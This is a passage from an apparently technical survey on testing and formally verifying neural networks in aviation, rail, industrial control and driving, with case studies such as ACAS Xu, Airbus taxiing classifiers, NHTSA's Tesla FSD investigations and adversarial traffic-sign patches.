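Downing and Bultan count both the errors and the kinds of error. Reading a 3 as an 8 is a different kind from reading an 8 as a 3, so ten digits allow 90 kinds. In two hours of tests around 1,000 images, the network LeNet1 produced 10,798 errors of 56 kinds, while LeNet5 produced 554 errors of 16 kinds. The figures are comparable because the images, radius and time limit were the same for both networks.

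When the balls around two images with different labels overlap, MuL2 does not count errors in the overlap, since the correct label there is uncertain. In tests with larger radii, this rule removed 1.8 to 3.6 per cent of reported errors. Like other rules based on recorded images, it cannot detect every change of meaning.

The tool was tested on a classifier that recognises 58 kinds of Chinese road sign with 98.08 per cent accuracy. It found 390 altered pictures of one warning sign that the network classified as a pedestrian crossing. Engineers can use such a pattern to decide where to look, although most of the 390 may come from a few fragile images.

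### Metamorphic testing and coverage

All these tests need a correct label for the nominal input. Metamorphic testing does without one by comparing the network's outputs on related inputs. For example, nobody may know the ideal steering angle for a photograph of a bend, but adding light fog should barely change it, and mirroring the picture should reverse it:

$$|f(\text{fog}(x)) - f(x)| \le \tau, \qquad |f(\text{mirror}(x)) + f(x)| \le \tau.$$

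If a network violates such a relation, and the relation holds for the pictures being compared, at least one of the network's outputs is wrong. The relation may not hold for every picture. For example, mirroring a picture with a keep-left sign changes what the driver should do. A network that satisfies the relation may still be wrong on both pictures, as when it misses the bend with and without fog.

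Tian, Pei and colleagues used this approach in *DeepTest* (2018) on three networks from a public self-driving competition, and found thousands of errors with changes such as blur, rain and fog. They let the steering output for an altered image deviate more when the network's usual error was larger. This reduces false alarms but makes the test easier for networks that steer badly.

Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. Wang and colleagues divide the measures for this into neuron coverage and input-domain coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test activates. It resembles the share of program lines that tests run in conventional software testing, but is much less informative. In the two-input network, the nominal input activates both units, so one passing test on that input gives 100 per cent coverage but misses the counterexample at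 $x_2 = 0.04$.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that test sets built to increase neuron coverage found fewer defects and contained images that looked less natural. Downing and Bultan compared MuL2 with DeepHunter, which alters images to increase neuron coverage, on ten digits. MuL2 found fewer kinds of error than DeepHunter at a radius of 9 but more at 9.5, so the comparison depends on the radius as much as on the search method.

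Input-domain coverage measures how much of the intended domain the tests include. If engineers describe the domain by ten attributes with three values each, such as clear, rain or snow for weather, there are 59,049 combinations. A set of fewer than 20 tests can include every pair of values, but it may miss an error that occurs only in rain, at night and on a bend. The measure also cannot account for attributes that nobody listed.

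### Comparing attack, corruption and proof figures

When the network, region and test images are identical, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and proofs give a lower bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds for networks of one design, trained either adversarially or with their version of certified training. The results below are for CIFAR-10.

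| $L_\infty$ radius | Training | Right on unaltered images | Right under AutoAttack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 2/255, the true robust accuracy of the certified network is between 65.08 and 68.39 per cent. The adversarially trained network's is known only to be at most 72.41 per cent. That network may be the more robust of the two, but nobody has shown that it is. Its verified accuracy of about zero is a rough estimate, because the verifier tried only ten images, for up to 1,000 seconds each, and proved none of them robust. If a quarter of all images were provable in that time, a sample of ten would still contain no provable images about once in 18 attempts.

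Corruption accuracy averages over the corrupted versions of each image, whereas accuracy under attack counts an image as wrong if a single perturbation succeeds. An image that the network gets wrong in only one of 75 corrupted versions therefore still scores 74/75 for corruption accuracy. The 92.78 per cent under corruption and the 73.71 per cent under attack also come from different networks, so the gap between them does not measure how much harder attacks are.

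The choice of test images matters just as much. With the same network design and radius, one training method on RobustBench reaches a robust accuracy of 70.69 per cent on CIFAR-10 but 42.66 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Testing on a smaller sample of the same images can also shift a result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images to save computing time, and its figures were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, a larger difference than the 0.38 points between the fourth and fifth networks there.

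## Case studies from aviation, rail and industrial control

Most of the networks discussed so far come from research benchmarks. Engineers have also assessed networks proposed for aircraft, trains and industrial plants. In these cases, the task determines the requirement, and the input region checked has to match that requirement.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu system helps unmanned aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. Because the table takes up too much memory, they trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space.

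*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the prototype, which has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

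All five inputs have physical units, so engineers can write requirements for whole ranges of situations instead of for balls around nominal inputs. For example, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check that the network advises a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Limits on the five inputs define "directly ahead" and "moving towards", so the perturbation region is a five-dimensional box that coincides with the functional set. A proof covers every such encounter.

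In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) credit Reluplex with proving ten properties of the early ACAS Xu networks. However, some of the properties do not hold on every network, and a quarter of the collision avoidance checks in the verification competition ended in a counterexample.

These properties cover only selected situations. Gopinath and colleagues looked for further safe regions in one of the networks with DeepSafe, their clustering method. They grouped 2,662,704 labelled inputs into 7,246 clusters and gave Reluplex up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest. It proved 18 regions completely safe and 9 safe against some of the wrong advisories. It reached no result for three and found counterexamples in six. (They do not account for the other four.)

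Gopinath and colleagues repeated the search with the intruder's heading and both speeds fixed at values typical of the cluster, to exclude unrealistic counterexamples. Errors remained in four of the six regions, including strong left turns where a strong right turn was correct. ACAS Xu experts accepted these as genuine errors but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

The 18 proofs cover a small part of the input space. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters with $L_2$ distance, which Reluplex cannot handle, so they checked the $L_1$ ball of the same radius. In five dimensions, the $L_1$ ball has about 5 per cent of the volume of the $L_2$ ball.

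### Collisions in the closed loop

All these checks concern single advisories. Bak and Tran instead studied the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the situation that the networks receive a second later. Their assumptions favour the system, with perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that obeys every advisory at once, turning at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The two aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, and the system fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

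Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all the collision states into small cells by position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, they calculated exactly which states could have led there from one second earlier. This is possible because the equations of motion are linear while the rate of turn stays fixed.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on every grid point, and discarded the points where the networks would have given a different advisory.
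4. They repeated the calculation from the remaining states until none were left or one lay beyond the starting distance.

If no states remain for any cell, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If a path leads back to the starting distance, that path is a collision course for the rounded system. Bak and Tran then refined the grid until they found courses on which the original networks, without rounding, also allowed a collision.

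Such collisions are avoidable. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second, the highest speed in the study, need about 25 seconds to cover the starting distance. An immediate strong turn held for that time would move one of them about 17,000 feet sideways. The advice is therefore at fault. The study's favourable assumptions of perfect sensors and a predictable intruder strengthen this finding, because the system does not meet its requirement even under those conditions.

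The same assumptions weaken a proof of safety. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe after limiting the aircraft's speed more strictly, but their proof does not cover sensor noise, delayed turns or an intruder that manoeuvres. It also checks the separation only once a second, so two aircraft closing at more than 1,000 feet per second can cross the whole danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states could extend the analysis to continuous time.

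Christensen and colleagues report that earlier researchers proved closed-loop properties for HCAS, which advises horizontal turns, and VCAS, which advises vertical manoeuvres. Both are simplified open-source systems.

### Airbus's runway-object classifier

Pilots have to watch for vehicles, people and other aircraft while taxiing, and Airbus is developing networks that recognise them in camera images. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) assesses a prototype that Airbus does not intend to use in service. The prototype has about 8,000 ReLUs and takes a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels centred on the object. It classifies each image as "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" or "negative", which means no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3 per cent) correctly.

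For each of these 1,145 images, the functional set contains every picture the camera might take of the same object, in glare, at dusk or in rain. Elboher and colleagues checked much simpler regions: noise of up to 0.2 per pixel, brightness shifts of up to 0.5, contrast changes of up to 90 per cent, and combinations of noise and brightness shifts.

Elboher and colleagues used the verifier Marabou, which takes separate limits on each input. They therefore expressed brightness as an extra first layer of the network, which adds a single new input to every pixel of the nominal image. If the pixels may also vary separately, the same layer covers noise and brightness together. To model contrast, they made the new input a factor that multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed average brightness. They did not combine contrast with noise, because letting both the factor and the pixels vary would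 make the layer multiply two unknowns, which verifiers for linear layers cannot handle.

Each image had a grid of 30 combinations of noise and brightness settings. A counterexample for one combination is also a counterexample for every larger one, and a proof covers every smaller one. The boundary between proved and refuted combinations is therefore shaped like a staircase, and the algorithm only has to follow it. On a grid of $m$ by $m$ combinations, the number of queries grows with $m$ instead of $m^2$. Following the boundary cut the number of Marabou queries by 59 per cent, to 13,231. For image contrast, where only one setting varies, a binary search cut the number by 62 per cent.

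Elboher and colleagues had to allow more than six hours per query and 80 hours per image. For noise and brightness, the analysis finished within these limits on 1,097 of the 1,145 images.

The classifier was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce camera noise but cannot predict the weather and the light. But part of the difference follows from the definitions. A noise ball of radius 0.1 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.1, so an image robust to noise must also be robust to brightness shifts of the same size. A more useful comparison would test each disturbance at the size it reaches at a real airport. The largest brightness shifts can also produce impossible images, since a shift of 0.5 raises a pixel from 0.8 to 1.3, above the maximum of 1.

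The regions checked do not include rain on the lens, motion blur or partly hidden people. Every proof also starts from an image already centred on the object, so none shows that the system would find the object in the full camera image.

### Bearing life and braking distance

In the 2023 study ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace considered a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Its inputs are indicators of the bearing's condition over a period of time.

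The requirements include stability within a tolerance and monotonicity, which means that the estimated life must not increase if the indicators show more damage. Engineers can often state the direction of an effect but not the exact value. Monotonicity relates two inputs, so a verifier has to consider two copies of the network at once.

Airbus researchers have studied networks that estimate an aircraft's braking distance. Such a network is a surrogate, a fast replacement for a simulation that needs too much computing power to run on board. An estimate that is too long wastes some runway, but one that is too short could send the aircraft off the end. The requirement is therefore one-sided:

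$$f(x) \ge d(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the simulated distance. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta proposed in 2020 to add a safety margin to the network's output and to bound the probability that the result is still too short. In 2022, Vidot and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver to check the monotonicity of a braking-distance network. Instead of a single yes or no, their method gives lower and upper limits on the share of the input space in which the network violates the property.

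Both methods assume that the reference behaviour is correct. If the simulation underestimates the distance on a wet runway, a surrogate whose estimates never fall below the simulation's can still underestimate it.

### A freight-train obstacle detector

Railway engineers express acceptable risk as a tolerable hazard rate, the number of dangerous failures allowed per hour of operation. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this rate as one failure every 100,000 years for SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level. It describes the usual accuracy of AI models, 80 to 99 per cent, as far too low to meet such limits, and reports that railways do not currently use AI where lives are at stake, such as in obstacle detection.

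Accuracy is measured per decision and a hazard rate per hour, so comparing them requires the number of dangerous situations per hour. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, make this calculation for a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the detector reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the limit at $10^{-7}$ per hour, or SIL 3, because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. For 1,000 trains running continuously, this allows slightly less than one such failure a year.

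They assume that the train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice in 24 hours. The detector may then miss at most

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{2/24} = 1.2 \times 10^{-6}$$

of these situations, about one in 830,000. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published error rates that no current image classifier misses fewer than 2 per cent, and they use 4 per cent in their example.

They close this gap with redundancy. Each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train has three such modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. A dangerous failure therefore happens only if all six channels miss the obstacle. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is the product of the six channels' probabilities of missing it.

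| Arrangement | Probability of a miss | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| One module | $0.04^2 = 0.0016$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Three modules | $0.0016^3 = 4.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ |

(Gleirscher and colleagues give $6 \times 10^{-5}$ for one module, which does not follow from their own inputs. The rate for three modules does.)

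The final rate is almost 300 times lower than the limit, but it assumes that the six channels fail independently. If one obstacle in 100,000 looks so much like the track bed that all six channels miss it, the hazard rate is at least $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, eight times the limit.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing for independence by identifying the pixels that determine each channel's answer and checking statistically whether the two sets of pixels are related. This provides indirect evidence of independence. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so a relation need not be a fault. Two channels may also rely on different pixels and still fail on the same dark object at night. The proposal relies on the cameras themselves to detect fog, snow and sandstorms and raise an alarm.

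Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a way to estimate each channel's error rate. They divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without changing the network's output. Testers draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared. They then suppose that the network overlooks one further kind of obstacle, which makes up a share $p_u$ of the images, and keep drawing until they would very probably have drawn one. If no such obstacle appears, they conclude that the classes are complete.

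The usual rule of about $3/p_u$ draws for 95 per cent confidence applies however the classes are defined. A share of 4 per cent requires 74 images, and a share of one obstacle in 830,000 requires about 2.5 million. The redundant design means that each channel can be tested with few images, but showing that the six channels do not fail together still takes a large number.

The calculation covers only situations with an obstacle or degraded images, so it gives no rate for needless stops, even though a false alarm in any of the six channels stops the train. Gleirscher and colleagues call the function certifiable today, but they assumed the 4 per cent rather than measuring it on a real detector.

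In a longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues extend the favourable conclusion to metro trains but not to high-speed passenger trains, because nobody has published reliable error rates for camera-based detectors at speeds above 120 km/h. They had planned to study obstacle detection for aircraft but switched to trains because the aircraft project lacked adequate specifications and data.

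### A cooling-tower controller at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has explored using a neural network to regulate the cooling towers of its Large Hadron Collider. The network imitates and would replace a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reviews this and similar projects.

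An earlier CERN team had verified selected properties of the cooling controller. One of them requires that the fans can reach a given range of speeds, which means that at least one input $x$ in the domain must satisfy

$$v_{\min} \le \text{fanspeed}(f(x)) \le v_{\max}.$$

Verifiers check statements about every input, so the team reversed the question and asked whether the fan speed stays outside this range for every input in the domain. A counterexample is an input that brings the fans to the required speed, and the network passes if the verifier finds even one. The check covers the whole domain instead of only inputs close to one reading, but it does not show that the fans run fast enough when the water is hot. The review gives neither the network's size nor the results of the checks.

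Process engineers usually care about behaviour over time. Fink and colleagues give the example of a temperature that should settle around 30°C and never exceed 60°C. One method calculates every state the plant can reach in one step, then two, and so on, but it usually proves safety only for a limited number of steps.

A barrier function can remove this limit. It is a function $B$ of the plant's state with three properties:

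- $B$ is zero or negative in every starting state.
- $B$ is positive in every unsafe state.
- If $B$ is zero or negative now, it is also zero or negative after the next step.

For example, let $B = T - 45$, where $T$ is the temperature, and suppose that the plant always starts at 45°C or below. If a verifier proves that the controller keeps the next reading at or below 45°C whenever the current one is, no later reading can exceed 45°C. The proof needs a model of how the fans affect the temperature, but it considers only one step, so tools for single-step properties can often handle it. Finding a suitable $B$ is harder, and Fink and colleagues describe it as an open research problem for large nonlinear networks.

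### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues examine a way to use a network without proving that it is always right, which they call a Safety Net. It requires a table that gives the correct answer for every input on a finite list. Engineers train a network on the whole list, run it on every entry, and store a correction wherever its answer differs from the table. In operation, the system looks for a stored correction first and uses the network's answer if there is none. The system therefore always agrees with the table on the listed inputs, though a less accurate network needs more corrections.

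Training therefore does not have to make the network generalise to unseen inputs, so there is no separate test set and overfitting is desirable. Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers | 3 layers of 100 units | 5 layers of 100 units |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
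| Correct without correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the Safety Nets' totals, 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, with at least 4,096 MiB for a table-based ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs. But that table describes a much fuller system than either HCAS, which fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, or VCAS. A plain table with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would need only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets use. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could reduce the VCAS Safety Net to 20 MiB. The experiment shows that the construction works, but any memory savings would have to come from larger systems.

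The number of grid points limits how large those systems can be. With 40 values per input, three inputs give 64,000 combinations, four give 2.6 million and five give 102 million. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states per network. At 20 microseconds each, a computer could check them in under seven hours. If 2.23 per cent needed correction, as in VCAS, that network's corrections would need about 560 MB even in the compact format, but a current flight computer has only 512 MB of memory. With ten inputs of 40 values, the check alone would take more than 6,000 years. An exhaustive sweep is therefore practical for three or four inputs, possible for five or six if the grid is coarse, and infeasible for images, even ones as small as the runway classifier's.

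The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In operation, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between them. HCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that moves its assumed position by almost 1,600 feet, three times the separation that counts as a near collision. A Safety Net also reproduces any mistake in the original tables.

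An earlier version, from 2021, covered the space between grid points. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes, used verifiers to check the network's advice throughout each box, and stored corrections for the boxes where they had no proof. They did this only for fixed speeds and one value of the time until loss of vertical separation.

### Physical quantities and camera images

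The proofs are most extensive where a few numbers describe the whole situation. The table lists how many values can vary in each assessment.

| Assessment | Values that vary | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, single step | up to 5 | every encounter within stated limits |
| ACAS Xu, closed loop | 5 | every encounter with an intruder that flies straight |
| Safety Nets | 3 or 4 | every grid point |
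| Runway classifier, noise | 1,024 | a ball around each test image |
| Runway classifier, brightness | 1 | a line through each test image |

The brightness check shows that a large number of inputs does not by itself make a proof hard. The image has 1,024 pixels, but only one number varies. The region is therefore narrow, and it contains almost none of the other pictures the camera might take of the same object.

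Engineers can write down the whole functional set when the inputs are physical quantities, but for camera images they have to start from recorded examples. Closed-loop proofs are also harder for cameras, because engineers can calculate an aircraft's position a second after a turn but have no comparable formula for the next camera image.

Part of the difference in difficulty comes from network size, since an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and the runway classifier has about 8,000. Having few inputs does not guarantee a favourable result. The clearest finding on ACAS Xu is that the prototype allows collisions. Researchers could establish this for the original networks because the inputs were simple enough to trace a collision back to its start.

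## Behaviour in operation

A local proof covers one version of a network, one perturbation region and one set of acceptable outputs. In use, the inputs, the program that runs the network and the equipment around it may all differ from what the proof assumed. A car can therefore make a dangerous mistake even if every proof about its network is valid.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how a weakness in a network becomes a danger on the road. Some condition, such as a sticker on a stop sign, triggers the weakness, so the network misses the sign and the car may fail to stop. A wrong output can also be harmless. If the network confuses an unfamiliar sign with another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops. After a crash, investigators have to work through these steps in reverse, and the crash alone does not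 show where the failure began.

### Inputs that no proof covered

Suppose engineers have proved that a network recognises the stop sign in a picture under every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A white sticker on the red sign changes some values by 0.8 or more, so the proof does not cover the picture with the sticker, and it remains correct even if the network misses that sign.

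Engineers can detect this cause if the car stores the image. They compare it with every nominal image, and if it differs from each one by more than 0.03 in at least one pixel, no proof covered the input. But almost every image from ordinary driving would also differ this much, because even a small camera movement changes some pixels by more than 0.03. The engineers therefore also have to find out what caused the error, for example by digitally removing the sticker and running the network again.

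Larger regions do not help if the nominal inputs leave out part of the domain. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many image collections used to train detectors. A detector trained on such a collection would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. Even if engineers proved that it recognises every pedestrian in the test set under noise and blur, the car's software might still predict that a scooter travelling at 20 km/h will move at walking pace.

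To find such gaps, engineers can label random scenes from operation and compare them with the test set. If a kind of scene makes up 1 per cent of operation, a sample of 299 independent scenes has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so an event that is 100 times rarer but 100 times more harmful carries the same risk, although finding it takes about 100 times as many scenes.

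### Changes to the model after the proof

Engineers often compress a network to fit a small chip, commonly by quantisation, which stores weights and intermediate values in fewer bits. The two-input network from the section on verifiers shows when this matters. Its proved margin is at least 0.1 if each input may move by 0.4.

Suppose the chip stores $h_1$ and $h_2$ as 8-bit numbers, whose 256 possible values cover 0 to 2.55 in steps of 0.01. Rounding shifts each value by at most 0.005 and the margin by at most 0.01, so the proof still holds. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, which cover 0 to 3.75 in steps of 0.25. At the input $(1, 0.1)$, the exact values 1.1 and 0.9 both round to 1, and the margin falls from 0.1 to $-0.1$. The nominal input still gives exactly 1.5 and 0.5, so a test on that input would not reveal the problem.

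According to *ARQ* (2024), existing quantisation methods often preserve accuracy but ignore robustness. The paper proposes choosing the number of bits for each layer with certified robustness as one of the goals. Earlier work used certification only after compression, to reject networks that had lost too much robustness.

Compression can also make networks more robust. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports that Costa and colleagues found 8-bit networks on small devices more robust to some attacks than the full-precision versions. Costa and colleagues used attacks that relied only on the networks' scores or class labels, and they had not adapted these attacks to the hardware. Rounding can hide the small changes in score that guide an attack, so an adapted attack might do better.

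Engineers can measure the effect of quantisation or a change of hardware by running the original and changed versions of a network on the same inputs. *ProCerDCL* (2026) describes a statistical test for this purpose. In its experiments, simulated 8-bit quantisation changed the predicted class of 2 out of 400 unaltered inputs. If the true share of changed predictions is 0.5 per cent, a test on 100 inputs has a 61 per cent chance of showing no change. Changing the hardware made almost no difference in these experiments, and robustness radii estimated on two generations of graphics processor had a correlation of 1.000. Both generations came from the same manufacturer, though, and the processor in a car may differ much more.

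Attackers can also exploit rounding differences between machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that a network could pass verification and misbehave only on a particular kind of machine.

The stored network can also change after installation. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) warns that radiation or deliberate interference can flip single bits in small devices. In the 8-bit example, the chip stores $h_2 = 0.5$ as 50 steps. Flipping the highest bit adds 128 steps, which raises the value to 1.78 and lowers the margin at the nominal input from 0.9 to $-0.38$. The paper proposes hardware that keeps three copies of the highest bit.

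To detect differences between the original network and the deployed program, engineers replay the stored input through both. If only the deployed program errs, the robustness proof did not apply to it. Replaying may miss a flipped bit in memory, because reloading the network can restore the correct value, so the device also needs to check its memory while it runs.

### Correct outputs that the system mishandles

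A network may detect a red light correctly, but the car may still run it because the planning software assigns the light to the wrong lane. Robustness proofs for the network do not cover that software. Investigators need a record of both the network's output and the car's subsequent action to identify this cause, because a video from outside the car shows only that the car ran the light.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes the same distinction in an investigation of Tesla cars that allegedly broke traffic rules. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asks separately whether the cars can detect signals, signs and lane markings and whether they respond appropriately. The letter opens an inquiry and does not establish either kind of failure.

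Experiments on traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars show how a system can override its network by design. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed a stop sign to a parked car for between one and three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. One car kept displaying the sign from memory until it had passed that place, although the camera image no longer contained a sign and an output of "no sign" would have been correct. This memory is useful when a lorry briefly blocks the view, but it gives the driver outdated information if a road worker shows a stop sign and then takes it away.

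### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detector, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

Four crashes in reduced visibility prompted NHTSA to begin a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that may be related.

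NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. NHTSA learned of more crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA suspects a defect in the degradation detector but has not established one. It is also unclear why FSD lost the vehicles ahead. If glare saturated the camera, the image might have contained no trace of a vehicle ahead. In that case no network could have found it, and the system should have rejected the image and warned the driver. If a person can still see the vehicle in the recorded image, the network missed something it should have detected. Investigators need the recordings to tell these cases apart.

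Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Anyone testing the detector has to specify the software version, because cars of the same model may behave differently if their versions differ.

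These figures are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because they include the number of vehicles equipped with FSD, 3.2 million, but not the distance those vehicles drove with FSD engaged in poor visibility. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, asks for monthly mileage by driving mode, the distances at which the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to respond after an obscurity appears. It defines reduced visibility partly by its effect, as conditions that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Engineers need measurable limits, such as a visibility of 100 metres, to test against that definition, so the letter also asks for the environmental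 parameters behind Tesla's figures.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions. The investigation still appeared to be open in October 2026, since the timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* lists neither a recall nor a closure. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used federal filings to report further deaths and noted that redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

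The first reports of a crash may establish little, as with one in Fairfield, California, on 13 October. A Tesla entered a closed stretch of motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody had shown that poor visibility played a part.

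### Imaging networks in new clinics

Freiesleben and Grote describe a diabetic eye network that could not grade many images from Thai clinics. The established cause was poor light. Rejecting an image is still a failure for the clinic, but the harm differs from that of a wrong diagnosis because the patient gets no result rather than false reassurance.

A network that used hooks at the edges of X-rays to diagnose pneumonia could fail in a way that is hard to notice. A small norm ball around an X-ray with a hook contains only images that still show the hook. Engineers could therefore prove that the diagnosis is robust within that ball, even though it depends on a hook that a new hospital's images may lack. They could test for this dependence by erasing the hooks and checking whether the diagnoses change.

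A hospital that is new to the network can compare the network's answers with its own diagnoses before relying on them, but a small sample leaves much uncertainty. If the network is right on 90 of 100 local images, its true accuracy there could be from about 82 to 95 per cent. The hospital needs a separate sample for each scanner or department if their images differ, because a good overall result can hide poor accuracy on one of them.

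### Attacks on traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars

Field evidence can also show fewer failures than laboratory tests suggest. Researchers have often fooled networks that read traffic signs, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed consistent success against one commercial car in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues presented a much broader study at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

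Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four of the following five cars but do not reveal which four: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise the 25 mph speed-limit sign, so one recognises both. The researchers used three published attacks that add patches to a sign to hide it from the car's recognition system. They designed each patch on two publicly available networks because they had no access to the cars' own.

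The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and design network, with three runs of each. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign in every run. The attack succeeded in every run of the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the car that recognises both signs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

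The two averages measure different things. The original papers reported attacks on research networks and generally measured success as the share of camera frames in which the network missed the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, so an attack that hides a sign must defeat every chance to detect it. If there are $k$ chances and the attack defeats each with probability $q$, independently of the others, it hides the sign completely with probability $q^k$. With ten chances and $q = 0.9$, this is only 35 per cent. The same memory helps an attack that makes the system detect a sign that is not there, because one false detection is enough. If this attack succeeds at each chance with probability $q$, its overall success rate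 is $1 - (1-q)^k$, which is 65 per cent for ten chances even if $q$ is only 0.1.

When Wang, Xie and colleagues included memory in a model of the system, the success rates of some earlier hiding attacks fell from between 50 and 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network. This does not prove why the attacks failed on real cars. The one car without such memory resisted every attack, and the two successful attacks both fooled the same car, which had it. They say only that memory might be a major factor. The patches may also have worked poorly against the cars' unknown networks.

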